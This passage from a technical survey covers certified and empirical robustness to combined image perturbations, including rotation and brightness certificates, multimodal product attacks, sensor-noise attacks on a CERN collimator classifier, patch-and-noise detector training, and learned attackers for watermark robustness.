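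The contrast settings add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. An attack therefore alters the spread of the defender's random brightness values as well as their centre. Li and colleagues first replace $p_A$ with a value $\tilde p_A$ that remains valid after this rescaling, and do the same for $p_B$. They can then certify every attack (k, b) for which

$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{k}{\sigma}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\Big)^2}<\frac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\Big)$$

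where σ and τ are the standard deviations of the random contrast and brightness settings.

Suppose both are 0.4, $p_A$ is 0.95 and $\tilde p_B=1-\tilde p_A$. For a contrast factor of 1.22 and a brightness change of 0.1, $\tilde p_A$ is 0.94. The left side is 0.59 and the right side is 1.55, so the certificate holds. For a contrast factor of 0.6 with no brightness change, $\tilde p_A$ drops to 0.76. The left side is 1.28 and the right side is 0.71, so there is no certificate.

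The formula leaves out clipping, and clipping breaks the condition. If the program clips at 1, brightening a pixel from 0.9 by 0.2 and then darkening it by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover an attack that pushes pixels past the limits of an ordinary image file.

Li and colleagues also treat the combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation as resolvable. Two Gaussian blurs do make one wider blur, but the claim is more doubtful for translation. Li and colleagues fill the gap at the edge with a reflection of the image, so shifting the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place right and then back loses the 4. Shifts would add up exactly if the image wrapped around.

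### Covering a rotation with balls

Li and colleagues return to pixel noise for rotation and scaling. As the angle changes, the rotated copies of an image trace a curve through the space of images. They choose many angles and use ordinary smoothing to certify an $L_2$ ball around the copy at each one. Let R be the smallest certified radius, and M the largest distance from any point on the curve to its nearest chosen copy. If M is smaller than R, the balls cover the whole curve, and the prediction is the same at every angle.

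The hard part is bounding M, because the distance could peak between any two angles the program checks. Li and colleagues measure the distance on a finer grid and bound it between grid points with a Lipschitz limit on how fast it can change with the angle. For rotations on CIFAR-10, they used 556 angles with 200 finer steps between neighbours. Only the 556 rotated copies need votes from the network, since the finer grid requires only image arithmetic.

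The balls can also cover some added noise. If the attacker rotates the image and then adds noise of $L_2$ size s, the result lies within M + s of a chosen copy. With R = 0.64 and M = 0.3, the certificate would cover noise of size up to 0.34.

### What TSS can certify

The table shows certified accuracy in percent. "Rotation, brightness and noise" means all three changes to the same image.

| Changes | Ranges | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
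|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 82.4 | 61.4 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6 | 30.4 |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 61.4 | 26.8 |
| Rotation, brightness and noise | as above, $L_2$ up to 0.05 | 55.2 | 26.6 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8 | 26.4 |
| Scaling and brightness | ±30% each | 54.2 | 23.4 |
| Scaling, brightness and noise | as above, $L_2$ up to 0.05 | 51.2 | 22.6 |

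Adding a brightness change to rotation or scaling lowers certified accuracy by two to five points. Wider ranges reduce it further. For rotation with brightness on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 70.2 percent at ±10 degrees and ±10 percent, and 61.4 percent at the wider ranges in the table. Each figure comes from 500 images, so a difference of 0.2 points is one image.

For rotation, brightness and noise on CIFAR-10, the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried left the smoothed model with 64.0 percent accuracy and an ordinary network with 0.4 percent. The smoothed model's true robust accuracy on those test images is therefore between 55.2 and 64.0 percent, barring a small chance of sampling error in the certificates. On ImageNet the range is wider, from 26.6 to 36.4 percent.

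The noise in these combinations is very faint. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.05, an attacker can change about 160 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 each. The $L_\infty$ noise that Rowe and colleagues added after rotation can be 35 times larger in $L_2$, so these certificates allow far too little noise to cover that attack.

A larger σ increases the radius only up to a point. For rotation on ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy from 9.8 to 30.4 percent, but raising it to 1.0 reduced certified accuracy to 20.0 percent. Clean accuracy fell with each increase, from 55.6 to 46.2 to 32.2 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for an ordinary network.

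### More parts and wider ranges

TSS needs a separate derivation for each combination. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure for resolvable changes. At points on a grid, the procedure estimates the fastest the vote for the correct class can fall as the attacker moves the settings away from "no change". It then adds up the estimates along the path to the attacker's settings. If the total can't bring the vote below one half, the procedure certifies the image. But the estimates come from random samples, so a strict proof would also need a margin for their error.

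These are the results on ImageNet, again for 500 images. Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power.

| Parts | Changes and ranges | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brightness ±0.4 | 69 |
| 1 | Contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 68 |
| 1 | Shifts ±56 pixels | 49 |
| 2 | Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62 |
| 2 | Gamma 0.8 to 1.4, contrast 0.6 to 2.0 | 62 |
| 2 | Brightness ±0.2, shifts ±56 pixels | 46 |
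| 2 | Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, shifts ±25 pixels | 9 |
| 3 | Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, brightness ±0.2, shifts ±15 pixels | 6 |
| 4 | Shifts ±3 pixels, blur 1 to 3, brightness ±0.1, contrast 0.95 to 1.05 | 20 |

Contrast and brightness give the fairest comparison because their ranges are the same alone and together. Combining them lowers certified accuracy from just under 70 percent to 62 percent. The four-part combination scores higher than the three-part one only because its ranges are narrower, with shifts of 3 pixels instead of 15 and a contrast change of 5 percent instead of 20.

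Which parts are combined also matters more than how many. Combining brightness with shifts of up to 56 pixels gives 46 percent, but combining contrast with shifts of less than half that size gives 9 percent. Korzh and colleagues explain that random contrast and shifts together "over-smooth" the classifier, so the correct class often gets less than half the vote. The method then can't issue a certificate, even if no attack would succeed. The 9 percent may therefore reflect the limits of the method more than those of the network.

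Li and colleagues also exceeded the four-part result, certifying 32.8 percent on ImageNet for the same four types of change, with shifts of up to 10 pixels and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20 percent. They used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, while Korzh and colleagues used 1,000, which could explain some of the difference. Both results depend on the assumption that shifts add up.

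### Changes without a formula

Some changes, such as zoom blur and pixelation, aren't resolvable, and many have no simple formula. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to imitate such a change. One part of the network encodes the image, another encodes the strength of the change, and a third turns the sum of the two codes back into an image. Because the codes are added, smoothing can work on their sum. Extra noise inside the network covers any part of the change that isn't additive, but makes the radius smaller. The proof applies to the imitation, so it carries over to the real change only if the two are close enough. Hao and colleagues bound the imitation's error and conclude that it has a negligible effect on the radius in practice.

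### Separate certificates don't combine

A defender cannot certify each type of change separately and combine the results. The diagonal shift example shows why, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. It considers an attacker who edits text and adds $L_2$ noise to an accompanying image. Each change can stay within its own certified limit while the two together exceed what the votes can guarantee. The same problem affects certificates for a union of norms, such as those in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024).

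Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate and test it on a safety filter that labels pairs of text and image. The test pairs are ones the filter labels unsafe even though it classifies each half as harmless. Certifying only the image gave an average radius of 3.99, and certifying only the text covered an average of 3.26 added tokens (short pieces of text). With the joint certificate, the radius was still 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token.

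These radii are so large mainly because the filter labels a pair unsafe whenever the smoothed probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.0046 percent. With σ = 1, even a pair that gets half the votes for "unsafe" would have an image radius of 3.9. Such a low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to get unsafe content through, but may also make the filter block many harmless pairs.

### Proofs without random votes

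Each certificate from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1 percent. Deterministic verification avoids this by computing limits on every pixel value over a range of angles, and then on the network's outputs. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* points out that bounding each image operation separately often gives limits too loose to be useful. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) instead treat each geometric change as a single function. Their method runs up to 526 times faster than its predecessor and covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They write that compositions fit the same framework, but don't work them out.

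*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* goes further by describing the view of a flat object, such as a road sign, with six camera parameters, three for direction and three for position. A single formula therefore covers a camera that turns and moves at once, although the worked example varies only the sideways angle. None of this work provides a deterministic proof of robustness to the long chains of colour, rotation and noise in Hsiung and colleagues' attacks.

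### What does a certificate cover?

A certificate covers only the listed changes, in the given order and within the given ranges. A certificate for rotation followed by faint noise doesn't cover a hue shift or a larger rotation. It also depends on details of the image processing. For example, when Li and colleagues rotate a picture, they black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in it.

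The guarantee may also be hard to use on an image that has already been attacked. For $L_2$ noise, a defender can certify the image that arrives. If the certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the original image lies within that radius and must get the same label. Fischer and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for rotations, because rotating an image back doesn't recover the original pixels. Most certificates for rotation therefore start from the clean image, which the defender never sees. They show how often a model is robust on a test set, but don't certify its answer on an incoming image. To certify that answer, Fischer and colleagues compute bounds that cover every original that could have produced the image, which takes longer and gives looser guarantees.

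Two recent papers change how the defender specifies which perturbations are allowed. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them with text prompts. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a list of them. Its method finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and adds noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. The certified region is then a stretched ball that may include several kinds of natural change at once.

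At σ = 0.5, their method certified 92 percent of 100 test photographs in a smile-detection task, compared with 45 percent for ordinary smoothing. The two methods scale the noise differently, so these percentages don't refer to equally large regions. The proof also assumes that the noise keeps the shape chosen for the clean image. A defender who receives an attacked image would find different neighbours and use different noise, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the defender's prediction.

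## How is the idea used outside single-image classification?

The attacks described so far make several changes to one image so that a classifier mislabels it. Many models take inputs with several parts, such as a picture and its caption or the readings of two sensors, and an attacker may change every part. Other models take one image but detect people in it or extract a hidden message. Researchers have used combined perturbations in both settings, making the changes either in sequence or all at once.

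### Changing several parts at once

Suppose an input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the attacker can change each within its own budget. The allowed set is then a product, which contains every pairing of an allowed first part with an allowed second part:

$$A(x_1,x_2)=A_1(x_1)\times A_2(x_2)$$

An attack that changes both inputs of a two-input model composes two perturbation types. They change different numbers, so their order makes no difference. A union adversary changes only one of the inputs in each example. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) studies this weaker attacker on models with three inputs each, and finds that a worst-case change to any one input can fool standard models.

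With $L_\infty$ budgets of equal size, the product is nothing new. The largest change in the whole input is the larger of the two parts' largest changes, so

$$\|\delta_1\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \|\delta_2\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker is an ordinary norm-bounded adversary on a longer input, and PGD works without modification. If the budgets differ, the set of allowed perturbations is a box with unequal sides, and dividing each part by its budget turns the box into an $L_\infty$ ball.

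Two $L_2$ budgets of ε behave differently. The squared lengths add up, so the total change can be as long as

$$\|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\|_2=\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2+\|\delta_2\|_2^2}\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.5, the product fits inside a ball of radius 0.71, so a certificate for $L_2$ noise of 0.71 on the whole input would cover it, but one for 0.5 would not. The product doesn't fill the ball, because a change of length 0.6 to the first part alone is inside the ball but exceeds that part's budget.

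Against a linear classifier, the damage from the two parts adds up, as it does for two kinds of noise on one image. Giving each part its full budget is easier to justify here, though, because no input value changes by more than its own part's budget allows.

### Two pictures of the same prices

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) tests a product attack on networks that predict whether the price of gold will rise or fall the next day. Each input is two greyscale images made from the same Shanghai Gold Exchange price history: a chart of prices and trading volume over 15 days, and a grid of 15 technical indicators over the same days. Early fusion stacks the two images as channels of one input, while late fusion gives each image its own network and combines their outputs near the end.

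The attacker adds $L_\infty$ noise of up to 1/255 to the chart, the indicators or both. The joint attack changes both simultaneously and, because they have the same budget, searches a single $L_\infty$ ball. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual direction, averaged over eight training runs. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and −1 means every prediction is wrong.

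| Network | No attack | Chart | Indicators | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, chart only | 0.109 | −0.088 | – | – |
| Small, indicators only | 0.079 | – | −0.186 | – |
| Small, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Small, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Late fusion helped the small network most when the attacker could change only the indicators. Ma attributes this to the untouched chart, which still provides usable evidence. But a network that mostly ignored the indicators would give the same result, and this one does seem to rely on the chart, since attacking the chart hurt it much more. A second view gave the ResNet-18 no useful protection. Noise of a quarter of a grey level on the indicators was enough to bring its score to −0.96.

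In the small networks, the losses from the two separate attacks add up to roughly the loss from the joint attack. With early fusion, the separate losses are 0.19 and 0.18, and the joint loss is 0.41. With late fusion, the separate losses are 0.15 and 0.04, and the joint loss is 0.19. A nearly linear model would behave this way. Ma also found that restarting PGD from random points made no material difference.

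The scores without an attack are so low that the benefit of fusion on clean data is uncertain. On 279 test days, random guessing would typically give a correlation of about 0.06 in either direction. The test set also includes only days when the price moved by at least 0.6 percent, which nobody could know in advance. With a threshold of 0.4 percent, early fusion scored −0.020, while the indicators alone scored 0.107.

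Nothing in the setting justifies the budget, and Ma describes the test as a stress test, not a model of a realistic financial attacker. Someone manipulating the gold price would change both images together, because both come from the same prices. The product set lets each image vary independently, so it includes pairs of images that no price history could produce.

Budgets also need not be equal, and other work on multimodal inputs sets them differently. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) shifts the budget between parts according to how vulnerable each is, which resembles an affine adversary more than a compositional one. *Band Together* (2026) gives pictures and texts separate budgets in an attack that makes a recommender system promote an item to many users. The picture's gradient mostly reflects one group of users and the text's gradient another, so the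 two changes can work against each other. An attacker with a full budget for each part may therefore gain less from the second part than expected.

### Noise that two sensors share

An attack on a neural network used at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, builds in the link between the parts. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it and watch two sensors that measure lost particles. The network helps by classifying stretches of the two signals as "channeling" (the crystal is well aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or "no channeling".

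Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, let the attacker add two kinds of noise at once. Fluctuations in the beam affect both sensors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. At time t, the change to sensor c is

$$\delta_{t,c}=\sigma_c\,(0.10\,u_t+0.02\,v_{t,c}),\qquad |u_t|\le1,\ |v_{t,c}|\le1$$

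where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of that sensor's signal within the window. Both sensors share $u_t$, but each has its own $v_{t,c}$. In units of $\sigma_c$, either reading can move by up to 0.12, but the two movements can differ by at most 0.04. The attacker can raise both readings by 0.12 but can't raise one by 0.12 and lower the other by 0.12. At each moment, the allowed pairs of changes form a hexagon that covers 31 percent of the square an independent attacker could use.

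The software subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation and fills short windows with zeros before passing the signal to the network. An attack on the processed numbers can therefore produce inputs that no raw signal could produce. For example, the readings 2, 3 and 4 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Raising the last value to 1.32 gives a mean above zero, which is impossible for processed data. Fink and colleagues prove that every $L_\infty$ ball around a processed window contains such impossible inputs. Their own attack changes the raw signal and computes gradients through the processing steps.

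They tested 296 windows, on which the network had 93.9 percent accuracy without noise. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, first as the attack software calculated it and then after a check with the real processing:

| Noise | Attack software | Real processing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and individual | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Independent, respecting the processing | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Independent, ignoring the processing | 9.5 | 76.7 |

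Most of the failures in the last row disappear because the inputs the software had found were impossible. In the first two rows, removing the restriction that the noise be shared lets the attacker lower accuracy by another 12.5 points.

The 79.4 percent figure is probably too high. A second software package running the same kind of attack reported 83.8 percent, so at least one of the packages missed some failures. As defined, the score also counts every window whose prediction stays the same, even if the prediction was wrong from the start. If the attack changed none of the wrong predictions, robust accuracy in the usual sense would be about 73 percent.

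Fine-tuning on attacked signals raised the score to 86.2 percent and clean accuracy to 94.3 percent, a gain of one correct window. At twice the budgets, it raised the score from 39.2 to 57.8 percent.

These budgets are better justified than most because Fink and colleagues chose them as a cautious upper limit on the fluctuations they measured in normal sensor data. But ordinary noise isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, so 79.4 percent is the accuracy under the worst noise of that size rather than what operators should expect.

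The network classifies overlapping windows as the crystal turns. A reading that appears in many windows must have the same value in all of them, so the attacker also can't choose the noise for each window separately. In one recorded scan, a single consistent perturbation still changed the predictions from "channeling" to "partial well" across a run of neighbouring windows. An operator could then miss the correct angle, although one scan isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

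### Patches and faint noise on the same image

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. Attackers can hide a person from it with a printed patch or patterned clothing. *PBCAT* trains detectors on pictures that combine a strong patch on some of the objects with faint noise over the whole picture.

The patch starts as a randomly placed square, with sides about 40 percent as long as those of the object's bounding box if that box is square. The method divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half where the loss has the largest gradients. It can change pixels in those squares by up to 64/255, and it adds noise of up to 4/255 across the whole image. Once the patch squares are fixed, the allowed perturbations form a product set with unequal $L_\infty$ budgets, 68/255 inside the squares and 4/255 outside.

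The main tests use the detector Faster R-CNN and three attacks that hide people. The scores are average precision in percent, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patch and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
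| Patch and noise, selected squares | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(One of the paper's own comparisons gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method.)

Combining the patch with noise helped greatly against patches, but against clothing the plain combination did worse than noise alone, and results improved only after the method also selected parts of the patch by gradient. Choosing half of the small squares at random gave 14.2 percent against AdvTexture, so the choice of squares matters as well as the broken-up shape. On clean photographs, the full method was only slightly less accurate than ordinary training, at 95.4 percent compared with 96.2 percent.

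The benefit varied with the detector. With the same training, DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, reached 56.8 percent against AdvCaT but only 16.8 percent against AdvTexture.

The training combines two perturbations, but no test image has both a patch and adversarial clothing. The results therefore show that training on combinations can protect against single attacks of an unfamiliar kind, but they do not show whether it protects against combined attacks.

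The budgets don't match what a physical attacker can do either. *PBCAT* acknowledges that nobody can add separate faint noise to every pixel of a street scene, and a printed patch can change a pixel by far more than 64/255. *PBCAT* uses the noise to expose the detector to changes across the whole image, because training on much larger patches made the detector less robust. Nearly all the tests are digital, with the adversarial clothing drawn onto a computer-generated person. The only physical tests are four videos of people wearing such clothing, and the trained detector found the people in most frames.

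### A learned attacker for watermarks

Watermarking software hides a message in an image, such as a code for the image's origin, and a second program reads the message. People often compress, crop or recolour images before passing them on, so the message has to survive several edits in a row. Developers usually train the software for this by applying random edits. *Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking* (Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned attacker to choose the edits instead.

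This attacker is a small network that selects up to two edits, one at a time. At each step it takes the current version of the watermarked image as input and selects an edit such as blur, rotation or JPEG compression. The image receives only the selected edit, but the gradient comes from a weighted average over all the possible edits, much as in the scheduling method of Hsiung and colleagues. The attacker is trained to cause reading errors, while the watermarking programs are trained to prevent them. The attacker's training also rewards varied choices. Without that reward, training on pairs of edits collapsed, and the watermark reader got 50.3 percent of the bits right, about the same as guessing.

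The attacker learns the type and order of the edits but not their strength. The stated objective also includes strength, but the formula for each step samples it at random from an allowed range. Training therefore searches for harmful pairs of edits but not for the most harmful strength of each edit.

Satheesh and colleagues measure success partly in usable bits. If the reader gets a share p of an n-bit message right, the usable capacity is

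$$n\,(1-H(p)),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A 128-bit message has 68 usable bits at 90 percent accuracy and 118 at 99 percent. The table compares random and learned edits in training, for three watermarking systems tested on pairs of edits:

| System (message length) | Bits correct, random | Bits correct, learned | Usable bits, random | Usable bits, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSeal 0.0 (96) | 96.1% | 97.8% | 77.8 | 86.0 |
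| VideoSeal 1.0 (256) | 82.9% | 82.7% | 96.1 | 108.3 |
| PixelSeal (128) | 95.2% | 96.5% | 98.8 | 107.7 |

Usable capacity rose by 9 to 13 percent. The paper's largest gain, 63.5 percent for PixelSeal, comes from a version trained against one edit at a time.

In VideoSeal 1.0, usable capacity rose although the share of correct bits fell slightly. This can happen because the formula gives a higher average capacity when accuracy varies between messages. If two 256-bit messages are each 80 percent correct, each has 71 usable bits. If one is 60 percent correct and the other perfect, the share of correct bits still averages 80 percent, but the average capacity is 132 bits. The learned attacker may have made some messages much easier to read and others harder.

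The gains also depend on the task. On videos from a new source, capacity under pairs of edits rose from 78.1 to 96.2 bits for PixelSeal but fell from 104.3 to 99.1 for VideoSeal 1.0. The gains depend on how the attacker learns, too. When Satheesh and colleagues replaced their attacker with a bandit method, PixelSeal's capacity under pairs of edits was 75.9 bits, below the 98.8 from random edits. They attribute part of their success to learning the order of the edits, but didn't compare their attacker with one that learns only which edits to use.

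The tests use smaller budgets for pairs of edits than for single edits. A rotation can reach 90 degrees alone but only 10 degrees in a pair, and the lowest JPEG quality rises from 40 to 60. Satheesh and colleagues report that three or more edits would either have to be much weaker or leave the image unusable. That is a sensible limit for someone who wants to keep using the picture, though they don't measure how strongly people edit images in practice. The scores are averages over a fixed list of edits. An attacker who picked the worst pair and settings for each image would leave fewer usable bits.
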